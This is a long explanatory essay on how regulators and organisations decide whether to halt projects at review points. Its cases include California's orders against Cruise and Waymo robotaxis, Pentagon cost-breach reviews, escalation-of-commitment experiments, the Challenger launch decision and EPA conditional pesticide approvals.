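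The DMV and the FAA both relied on a company for the evidence they needed to judge it. Under California's old rules, a company had to report crashes to the DMV only for cars on a testing permit. The state requirement therefore ended at deployment, when more cars would be on the road, though federal rules still required crash reports. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. The 2026 rules require companies to report crashes and stalled cars from deployed fleets too.

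Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. It resumed testing in several cities with drivers on board but never regained permission to drive without them in California. In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the technology into driver assistance for its own cars.

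GM ended Cruise's service. The DMV had only suspended it, and would have lifted the suspension if the company had satisfied the department. But the suspension surely contributed to GM's decision, because it left Cruise spending heavily without revenue from driverless rides while its main rival expanded.

Driverless taxi service kept expanding in California after Cruise's suspension. The order against Cruise did not apply to its rival Waymo, so Cruise's former passengers could ride with Waymo instead. On March 1, 2024, less than five months after the suspension, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. They approved service in San José in May 2025 and in further parts of Northern and Southern California in August 2026. By September 2025, Waymo was providing over a million trips a month in the state.

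### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

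The company itself stopped freeway rides the next day. Its federal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of a construction zone. Waymo updated its 3,871 affected cars between June 16 and 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25. Bay Area freeway rides were not due to resume until about the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

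After the fix, Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car went onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

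On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit.

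Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists freeway service in five of the 13 areas where the company operates. Waymo's cars run much the same software in every state, so the company would have had trouble defending a crash in Phoenix after California had found the same behaviour dangerous. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained person behind the wheel, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

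The ban was still in place at the end of November, and the DMV had given no date for ending it. By then Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed-lane problem. It had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to, already had a fix.

Waymo's overall safety record helps explain why stopping the city service as well would have been hard to justify. The company compared its first 271 million driverless miles with human driving over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It counted 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025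 for human drivers.

Waymo produced that comparison itself, but an independent study had a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study, which was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Neither average is a good measure of how safely the cars handle road crews on freeways, a rare situation in which they kept making the same mistake. The cars can have a good overall record and still be seriously dangerous in one setting, and the DMV's order dealt with only that setting.

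### Why these reversals were possible

The DMV had gained the power to make such a limited order only in April 2026, under new rules that let it cut a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road without suspending the whole permit. With Cruise, its only options had been a voluntary deal or a full suspension, and it tried the deal first. Under the new rules, it restricted Waymo within seven months. A milder penalty is easier to use, but a regulator could be tempted to keep restricting a company it ought to suspend.

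The procedure also favours a quick stop. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in place until the department is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. By contrast, a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market by default while the company contests its withdrawal.

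The same rules allow the DMV to suspend any car under an open federal recall of its driving system. The November recall covers Waymo's whole fleet, so the department could apparently have stopped the city service too.

Such orders also work because the regulator can find every vehicle. Airliners carry registration numbers, and only about 60 airlines flew the MAX. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it had no customers to notify and could update the fleet in two weeks. Ordinary cars are much harder to recall. Carmakers began recalling Takata airbags in 2008 because they could explode and spray metal fragments. More than 15 years later, millions of cars still had the airbags because their owners had not brought the cars in.

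Passengers also had substitutes. Airlines flew older planes for longer and cancelled some flights, but the MAX made up a small part of most fleets. A Waymo passenger could take the same trip on slower streets or call a taxi. That made the orders much easier to bear than the loss of a drug such as Elevidys, whose patients campaigned to get it back.

This may change as more people depend on driverless cars. When Waymo applied to expand in 2026, 29 groups and individuals wrote in support, including organisations for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Many expected fewer crashes or easier travel for people who can't drive. If the DMV has to stop Waymo's city service, it will probably face far more opposition than it did over Cruise.

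## How often do companies and governments cancel their own projects at review points?

A company reviewing its own project has money at stake, unlike California's DMV when it takes driverless cars off a freeway. Stopping saves the cost of the next stage but means admitting that the money already spent is lost. Drug companies still abandon most of the medicines they test, largely because they can't legally sell a drug that fails its trials. Most other projects face no such outside test, so the people paying for them have to decide for themselves that a project has failed.

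### Cooper's stage-gate method

Robert Cooper, a Canadian business researcher, developed the stage-gate method in the 1980s after studying why some new products succeeded and others failed. A project usually goes through five stages: a quick study of the idea, a business case, development, testing and launch. Each stage generally costs more than the last. At the gate before each stage, managers from several departments compare the team's results with agreed criteria and decide whether to fund the next stage. A company that cancels weak projects early loses little on each one and can move the staff and money to better projects.

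Cooper has long complained that many firms hardly ever kill projects at their gates. *Improving Go/Kill Decision Culture*, an article from Stage-Gate, the company Cooper co-founded, warns of "rubber-stamping rituals" that approve most projects with little resistance. McKinsey consultants Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017) write in *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’* that companies rarely delay or stop funding at a traditional gate. Participants therefore have little reason to prepare for the meeting, and serious problems come to light only late in development.

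These are practitioners' opinions. Both firms sell advice on running gates better, and neither article gives the number of projects companies stop at each gate.

Gupta and colleagues recommend releasing the money for the next phase only when senior managers sign for it. A project without a decision then runs out of money instead of continuing by default. But Gupta and colleagues also describe such approvals as "no-turning-back moments". If managers take that literally, having to sign could make them think harder about one phase but make it more difficult to cancel the project at the next.

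### How a strict gate can kill a good project

A company can also stop too many projects. *Get fat fast*, a simulation study from Tilburg University, examined projects whose managers underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can assemble a team, as often happens at the start of software projects.

Managers who cancel a late project may be ending a good product because they gave it too few people. Suppose a manager expects a first stage to take 40 engineer-months and plans for ten engineers, so the gate is four months away. The work turns out to need 60 engineer-months, and only six engineers have joined, so the stage will take ten months even if nothing else goes wrong. According to *Get fat fast* (2010), the pressure to catch up then drives some of the team to quit, which makes the project later still. The delay carries over into the second stage, and managers eventually conclude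 that the project isn't viable.

The study's remedy is to spend slightly more at the start and to concentrate on building the team before containing costs, although the company then also loses more on each bad idea. A simulation can show how a strict gate might end a viable project, but not how often this happens in real companies. The results do suggest that managers should check whether a team got the staff it was promised before they treat a missed deadline as evidence against the product.

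### Venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies over several funding rounds and can refuse to invest more before each one. These investors should be unusually good at deciding when to stop funding a company, since they are experienced, compete with one another and keep a share of the profits.

Isin Guler, a management researcher, studied how venture capital firms decide whether to end investments, then analysed American venture investments made between 1989 and 2004. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) reports that firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns declined from one round to the next.

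If investors stopped less often in later rounds only because the weak companies had already dropped out, the remaining companies should look more promising and returns shouldn't fall. But later rounds usually carry less risk, and investors may reasonably accept a lower return for that, so the decline in returns alone doesn't prove that they were making mistakes.

Guler attributes the pattern partly to politics inside the firms and partly to outside pressure. Other investors in the same company, and the institutions whose money a firm manages, may expect the firm to keep contributing. Laboratory experiments have found that individuals are also reluctant to abandon failing projects, but Guler's finding is a harder problem for gate designers because the colleagues and outside partners whom firms bring in partly to correct one person's bias can create new reasons to continue.

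Some firms are better than others at ending failing investments. *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, which covers investments from 1979 to 2001, found significant differences in this ability among venture capitalists, but no differences in how well they managed successful investments. This may be because signs of failure are more ambiguous and complex than signs of success, as Guler (2007) concludes in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*.

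Continuing can also make sense for an investor even when the company is a poor investment. In the blog post *Sunk Costs*, a venture investor describes trying to judge each new investment without regard to the money already spent. The investor's firm had nevertheless put more money into every company it had backed at the earliest stage, including a few where this was "marginal or outright bad". The investor explains that a firm that puts more money into only one in ten of its early investments gets a reputation for it and may stop hearing about the best start-ups. This is one firm's experience, but it shows how stopping can lose a firm future business as well as the money already invested.

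### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The American government has tried to make cancellation the default for major weapons programmes whose costs rise too far. The law requires the Pentagon to end such a programme unless the secretary of defense certifies in writing that it should continue.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 began mainly as a way to inform Congress about rising costs. Its supporters hoped that bad publicity would force the Pentagon to control them. Senator John Tower compared an early version to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

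Congress later made the law stricter. The Pentagon could once avoid reporting an overrun by updating the estimate it measured costs against, according to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service history (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016). In the defence act for 2006, Congress required the Pentagon to measure costs against the original estimate as well. In 2009 Congress added the presumption of termination.

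An overrun above the law's limits is called a breach. A breach is "critical" if the cost per unit is at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one. (A smaller "significant" breach, at 15% or 30%, only requires a report.) After a critical breach, the Pentagon must analyse the causes. To save the programme, the secretary has to certify that:

- the programme is essential to national security;
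- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the new cost estimates are reasonable;
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further cost growth.

A certified programme generally loses its most recent milestone approval, which is the Pentagon's permission to enter its current phase. The Pentagon must restructure the programme and approve it again. A fixed threshold triggers the review, but the department that wants the weapon uses its own judgement to decide whether the programme meets the tests for continuing. Congress receives the certification but doesn't have to approve it.

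The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy cost breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical (*Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2011). They involved 47 of the Pentagon's 134 major programmes, and 18 programmes breached more than once. The Pentagon declined to recertify only two, a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. It also ended five others, though GAO couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason. The review therefore stopped between 4% and 15% of the programmes that breached.

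The helicopter's cost estimate had assumed that its maker, Bell, would also be building the same frame for commercial customers, but that never happened. The army secretary said that the cost and schedule behind the choice of Bell were "no longer valid", and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. The Army still wanted a scout helicopter and started another programme in 2018, which it cancelled in 2024.

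### Problems with the cost threshold

The law measures cost per unit, and that number can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. It includes development costs, which stay the same however many weapons the Pentagon buys. Suppose a missile costs $1 billion to develop and $1 million apiece to build:

| Missiles bought | Development | Production | Total | Cost per missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
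| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 million |
| 500 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 million |

Halving the order saves $500 million but raises the cost per missile by 50%, which is a critical breach. Something similar happened when the Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because, according to GAO, it thought it needed fewer. The cost per shell rose by nearly 200%, while the total cost fell by 36%. Congress later let programmes keep their milestone approval if a change in the number ordered was the main cause of the breach and wasn't itself a response to problems.

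Officials can also adjust the size of an order to stay below the threshold. Schwartz and O'Connor recount that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of new AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager reportedly said this was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". In that case the law changed what the Pentagon bought even though no review took place.

The mandatory analysis of causes helps separate harmless breaches from serious ones. The Pentagon initially blamed the breach of its DDG-1000 destroyer on a cut from ten ships to three. The analysis found that the programme had also depended on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. Programme officials for an upgraded Apache helicopter blamed its breach on 56 extra aircraft, but cost analysts found that the programme would have had a critical breach even without them.

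Breaches also tend to come late. Of the 37 that Schwartz and O'Connor list from 2007 to 2015, 20 occurred when the weapon was already in production. By then the Pentagon has paid for most of the development and has fewer ways to restructure the programme. As with a nearly finished reactor, completing the project can look worth the remaining cost even if the whole project was never worth its total cost.

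### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1970. The Air Force began developing Sentinel in September 2020 and planned to deploy 400 missiles, reusing 450 existing silos.

In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the estimated cost per Sentinel missile had risen from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this increase of at least 37% a critical breach. After the review that followed, the Pentagon put the cost of a modified programme at $140.9 billion in July 2024, 81% above the September 2020 estimate, according to Washington Examiner's *DOD restructures Sentinel program after higher-than-expected spending*. That implies an original estimate of about $78 billion. Most of the increase came from the silos,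 launch centres and other ground equipment. The $140.9 billion excludes the missile's new warhead, which is expected to cost another $15.9 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the Sentinel programme anyway, but said the certification did "not indicate business as usual". He also withdrew its Milestone B, the approval to begin full development. The Pentagon has not published a report on the review, so outsiders can't check how it compared the alternatives.

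The main alternative was to keep the Minuteman III in service longer, which some members of Congress favoured. Critics of land-based missiles wanted to reduce or abolish them. The Air Force replied that it saw no workable way to extend the old missile's life in the long term. But delays to Sentinel mean that the Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050 anyway, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). The Air Force may still have been right, because old parts are becoming scarce and Sentinel is supposed to last until 2075. But the delay shows that whether there is a cheaper alternative depends heavily on what the Pentagon decides it needs.

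The restructuring has changed the construction plans. In 2025, the Air Force concluded that building new silos would be cheaper than repairing the old ones. It now plans to build 450, and up to 120 could be on land it would have to buy, according to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Army Corps of Engineers is due to take over some construction from Northrop Grumman, the main contractor. GAO sees the restructuring as a chance to finish the silo design and fix problems with the software, which is still behind schedule.

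Sentinel lost its Milestone B approval for full development, but work on the missile has continued. The Pentagon requested $4.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, mostly for research, development and testing, and Northrop Grumman is already making rocket motors for the first test flights and building a prototype silo. The Air Force planned to seek a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026, but its new cost figures were not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The Air Force expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s instead of 2029. By the time officials decide whether to restore the approval, development will have continued for more than two years without it.

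### Did the presumption of termination matter?

The Pentagon had to certify programmes with critical breaches even before 2009, so comparing the periods before and after gives some idea of what the presumption of termination added. GAO counted 33 critical breaches from 1997 to 2008, and the Pentagon refused to recertify the programme in two cases (6%). Schwartz and O'Connor count 20 more from 2009 to 2015, one of which (5%) led to the termination of a radio system for military vehicles.

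They also count the VH-71, a presidential helicopter whose breach dates from 2008, as a termination from the new rule's era. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced plans to cancel it in April 2009, a month before the presumption became law. The Pentagon later bought a different presidential helicopter. With so few terminations, the comparison could miss a modest effect, but there was clearly no large increase in cancellations.

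These counts may still understate the law's influence. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle meant to carry marines from ship to shore, breached the law's cost limits twice and was allowed to continue both times. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced its cancellation in January 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion, because it would cost too much to build and operate. Reports of repeated overruns probably made the cancellation easier, although the final decision came through the budget.

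Breaches have also become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with 5.7 a year from 1997 to 2009. Fear of the presumption of termination may have encouraged more realistic estimates. But the Pentagon also had tighter budgets, was starting fewer programmes and had already cancelled some of the worst ones. Schwartz and O'Connor note that few analysts credit the act itself with slowing cost growth.

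In practice, the presumption of cancellation mostly leads to restructuring and rarely to cancellation, because the official who can override it works for the department that wants the weapon. It also produces a lot of paperwork, some of it useful, since the analyses of causes have corrected the Pentagon's own explanations.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, wants to take that decision away from the Pentagon. Its *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* proposes that a programme with one or more critical breaches should continue only if Congress explicitly approves. If Congress did not act, the programme would end. This probably would not have stopped Sentinel, because Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert.

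## Why do decision-makers let projects through?

Sentinel survived its review partly because the Pentagon was judging its own programme. Many other projects pass their gates because they deserve to, or because the weak ones dropped out earlier. But decision-makers have also let projects continue when the evidence against them was strong. Psychologists have attributed this to people's reluctance to abandon their own past decisions. The design of a gate can also make stopping harder, depending on who bears the burden of proof, how evidence is collected and what officials can be blamed for.

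### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what has already been put into it. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played an executive at a declining company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others read that someone else had chosen. They then saw the next five years of results, in which the chosen division had recovered in half of the cases and was still losing money in the other half. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

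*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly and 46% (about $9 million) if it had done well. Students who had inherited a failing choice gave it far less than $13 million. The usual interpretation is that people spend more on a failing choice because they want to justify a decision they feel responsible for.

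Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Armstrong and colleagues adapted the case to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the original choice themselves. On average, they gave that choice 54% of the money after bad results and 55% after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also criticise Staw's design because Staw's students didn't have enough information to work out which division would earn more in future, so putting more money into the failing one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

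In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, a Polish team (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used a translation of Staw's original text. They report that their 365 participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, whether or not they had made the first choice. Staw also had his students explain their choice in writing, which may have strengthened their commitment to it. The Polish team left out this step.

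Two other tests were more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and it had lost money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

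There is better evidence that past spending itself makes people continue. Jackson and colleagues (2018) describe a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people persist more with a project when they have already spent more money or time on it. The venture capital firms that stopped less often in later rounds fit this pattern, although finishing a project can also be sensible when little remains to be spent. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but Staw's experiment is weak support for treating it as the main reason gates fail.

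### Which remedies work?

In the late 1990s, marketing researchers gave senior executives a harder test than Staw's, because the case included the financial information needed to make the right choice. The executives had to decide whether to keep selling a new product that had done badly since its launch. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them continued, depending on the version of the case. The researchers gave the same financial information to 20 academic experts, who all chose to stop.

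The original article, *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), also tested five ways of helping managers stop. Giving them better information or having them write their own stopping rule at launch made little difference. Bringing in a new person to make the later decision worked best, followed closely by committing managers at launch to a rule already set for them. But neither remedy brought decisions fully into line with those of the control group, where 14 of 41 people still kept the product.

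The 2006 study examined why a new person helps. Its 142 participants were business students and mid-level managers. Some decided whether to launch an improved truck valve, with a promise of faster promotion if it succeeded. Others only gave anonymous opinions before the launch and then, in the scenario, spent two years on another project. Everyone who continued to the second stage learned that an unfixable production problem had kept sales well below the forecast. The company could expect to make more money by selling the equipment than by carrying on.

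Of the 130 people whose answers counted, 68 chose to carry on with the valve. Whether they had made the launch decision themselves had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for their beliefs about the valve, though the study was small and could have missed a modest effect. Initial optimism mattered more. People who had expected the valve to do well didn't lower their expectations enough after the bad news, even if someone else had launched it.

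A new decision-maker who already believes in the project may be no better than the old one. *Vicarious Entrapment*, which uses the Shoreham nuclear plant as an example of escalation, argues that people can also take over a predecessor's commitment if they feel a connection to that person. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989), conducted inside a working organisation, gave only conditional support to separating the first decision from later ones. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) questioned whether a change is always necessary.

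Making managers answerable for their decisions is another popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 article by Simonson and Staw, reported that accountability could reduce escalation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2021, using materials as close to the original as possible.

An outside regulator is new to a project at the first review, but by the third or fourth gate the same officials may have approved it several times and come to expect that it will work. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX and was among the last authorities to ground it, though it also wanted more evidence than the others did. Rotating the reviewers would help only if the new ones did not already think highly of the product.

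### The night before the Challenger launch

The burden of proof can matter as much as who makes the decision. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching.

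Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joint in time. They explained this to NASA in a teleconference. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineering vice-president, Robert Lund, therefore recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

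NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to be the whole explanation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't go against it and launch.

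Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers decided to recommend launching, without including the engineers in the decision, and NASA accepted the recommendation.

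A review before a shuttle flight normally required the contractor to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident that the engineers had instead been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund gave similar testimony. The engineers couldn't prove it because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold, so uncertainty that should have delayed the launch helped it go ahead.

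Better analysis might still have helped. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out the undamaged ones. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, all four launched with O-rings below 65°F had some heat damage, compared with three of the other 19. If the engineers had shown that comparison, NASA would have found it harder to dismiss the role of temperature, so the reversed burden of proof was only one reason for the outcome.

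No written rule forced Thiokol to approve the Challenger launch. Hardy's statement meant that the company could have stopped it by repeating its recommendation. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The formal default of "no" gave little protection because it relied on Thiokol to object, and Thiokol depended on NASA, which wanted to launch.

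### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's documents and interviews with those involved, and concluded that the launch decision had begun long before that evening. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) calls the process the "normalization of deviance".

The shuttle's design allowed no heat damage to the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and noted that each joint had a backup ring. They therefore classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights seemed already explained. After more serious damage, they did a new analysis and widened their definition of what was acceptable.

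On one 1985 shuttle flight, gas burned through a main O-ring and damaged the backup. NASA imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had dealt with the problem, but Mulloy waived it for each flight that followed. According to Vaughan, the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each step looked reasonable compared with the one before, though nobody would have approved the final level of damage at the start.

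The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this explanation gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that managers under schedule pressure had overruled engineers who knew better. Boisjoly's conduct supports that objection. He had warned Thiokol's management in a July 1985 memo that the seal problem could kill people, so at least one expert had not come to see the damage as normal.

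Vaughan's account better explains why NASA kept flying for four years with damaged seals, and why a sudden recommendation to stop surprised its managers. Perrow's better explains how Thiokol reversed itself within half an hour after its own engineers had objected. Vaughan's study of one disaster also can't measure how often accepting anomalies goes wrong. Engineers accept small ones in complicated machines all the time, usually without a disaster. It did go wrong again at NASA, where foam had fallen off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

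### Conditions that nobody checks

A conditional pass lets an official avoid choosing between refusal and full approval. The EPA has had this option since 1978, when Congress allowed it to register a pesticide while the company was still producing some of the required data. For a new active ingredient, the agency must find that using the pesticide in the meantime won't cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest.

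In 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, claimed that as many as 65% of more than 16,000 registered pesticides had been registered conditionally. GAO found the same year that nobody knew the true number. Staff couldn't change a product's status in EPA's database from conditional to unconditional after the company had supplied the data. They had also wrongly classed some registrations as conditional, for example when a company only had to change the wording on a package.

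GAO also found that EPA had no reliable way to track whether companies had sent the missing studies on time, or whether its own staff had reviewed them. So a pesticide could stay on sale for years without anyone checking whether the company had met the condition. EPA relied partly on other work to notice gaps, including the general review each pesticide undergoes every 15 years.

These failures may have been less dangerous than they sound, because many conditional registrations covered products almost identical to ones already on the market, and refusing them would have done little to reduce exposure. The condition mattered more for new chemicals such as clothianidin, an insecticide for treating seeds. EPA conditionally registered it in 2003 and asked Bayer for a field study of its effects on honeybees. Bayer submitted one in 2007, and EPA at first accepted it. In 2010 EPA scientists decided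 that the study was flawed and another was needed, but clothianidin remained on sale.

EPA agreed with GAO's recommendation to build a better tracking system. Federal courts have also made it harder to approve a product first and resolve doubts about it later. In 2015 an appeals court cancelled the registration of sulfoxaflor, another insecticide. EPA had first proposed a conditional registration because it lacked enough data on bees, then granted a full one without getting those data. The court's decision only delayed sulfoxaflor, which EPA registered again the following year for fewer uses.

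EPA has enforced one strict condition. When it registered the insecticide flubendiamide in 2008, it worried that the chemical would build up in streams and harm small animals there. Bayer and its partner agreed to request cancellation within a week of any later EPA finding that the risk was unreasonable. EPA made that finding in January 2016, but Bayer refused to comply and argued that the condition was unlawful. The agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation in July. Flubendiamide had been on sale for eight years, but the final dispute took only six months, far less time than Makena's withdrawal. Bayer had already agreed to the consequence, so most of the argument was about whether it had to honor that agreement.

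### Thresholds that are vague or easy to move

A gate without a clear threshold lets people treat almost any result as a reason to continue. In one laboratory experiment, participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. When the product began to fail, those who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending, while those who had received clear feedback did not. The ambiguity had less effect when participants had a standard to judge the results against.

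Decision-makers can waive or change even a clear threshold. NASA waived its launch constraint, the Pentagon updated the estimates it measured overruns against, and the FDA approved Exondys 51 although it restored far less dystrophin than agency staff had thought necessary. In each case someone could argue that the original limit was too strict, and sometimes that is true. Cuadrilla also called England's tremor limit too strict.

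Fixed thresholds also have problems. The cost limits for weapons programmes penalised the Army for buying fewer artillery shells, although the total cost fell. An official applying a badly chosen threshold may do more damage than one using judgement. Still, the 1997 product-launch experiments support using rules set by outsiders rather than rules decision-makers set for themselves. A sensible compromise would be to let officials change a threshold only between projects, or to require approval from someone with no stake in the current project.

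### Evidence from the applicant

Regulators often depend on the applicant for evidence against its own product. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and Cruise knew about the dragged pedestrian before California's DMV did. A role-playing exercise in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) suggests how far managers may go to protect a product. Groups acted as the directors of a drug company that sold a dangerous medicine. None of the 57 groups in the standard version agreed to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When other people judged that behaviour in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible.

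Participants in a role-play don't risk killing anyone, so they may act more ruthlessly than real directors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

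The researchers themselves assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. But it suggests that a regulator can get much more honest evidence without doing all the testing itself.

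That remedy works best when an outsider can repeat the measurement. Anyone with the right equipment can test a chimney's emissions, but working out how an aircraft's software behaves in every situation takes people who know the design, and most of them work for the manufacturer. Regulators who refused to rely on them at all would take much longer to review the software and might understand it less well.

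### Pressure from rivals

Competition can make an inspector more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, because the driver could easily go elsewhere next time. The study did not assign competitors at random, but the loss of customers makes it plausible that competition caused the leniency.

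Companies feel similar pressure before a regulator gets involved. In 2011 Boeing was considering an entirely new airliner to replace the 737. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, then agreed to buy 260 planes from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which was quicker. That decision led to the MAX and to the handling problem MCAS was meant to correct.

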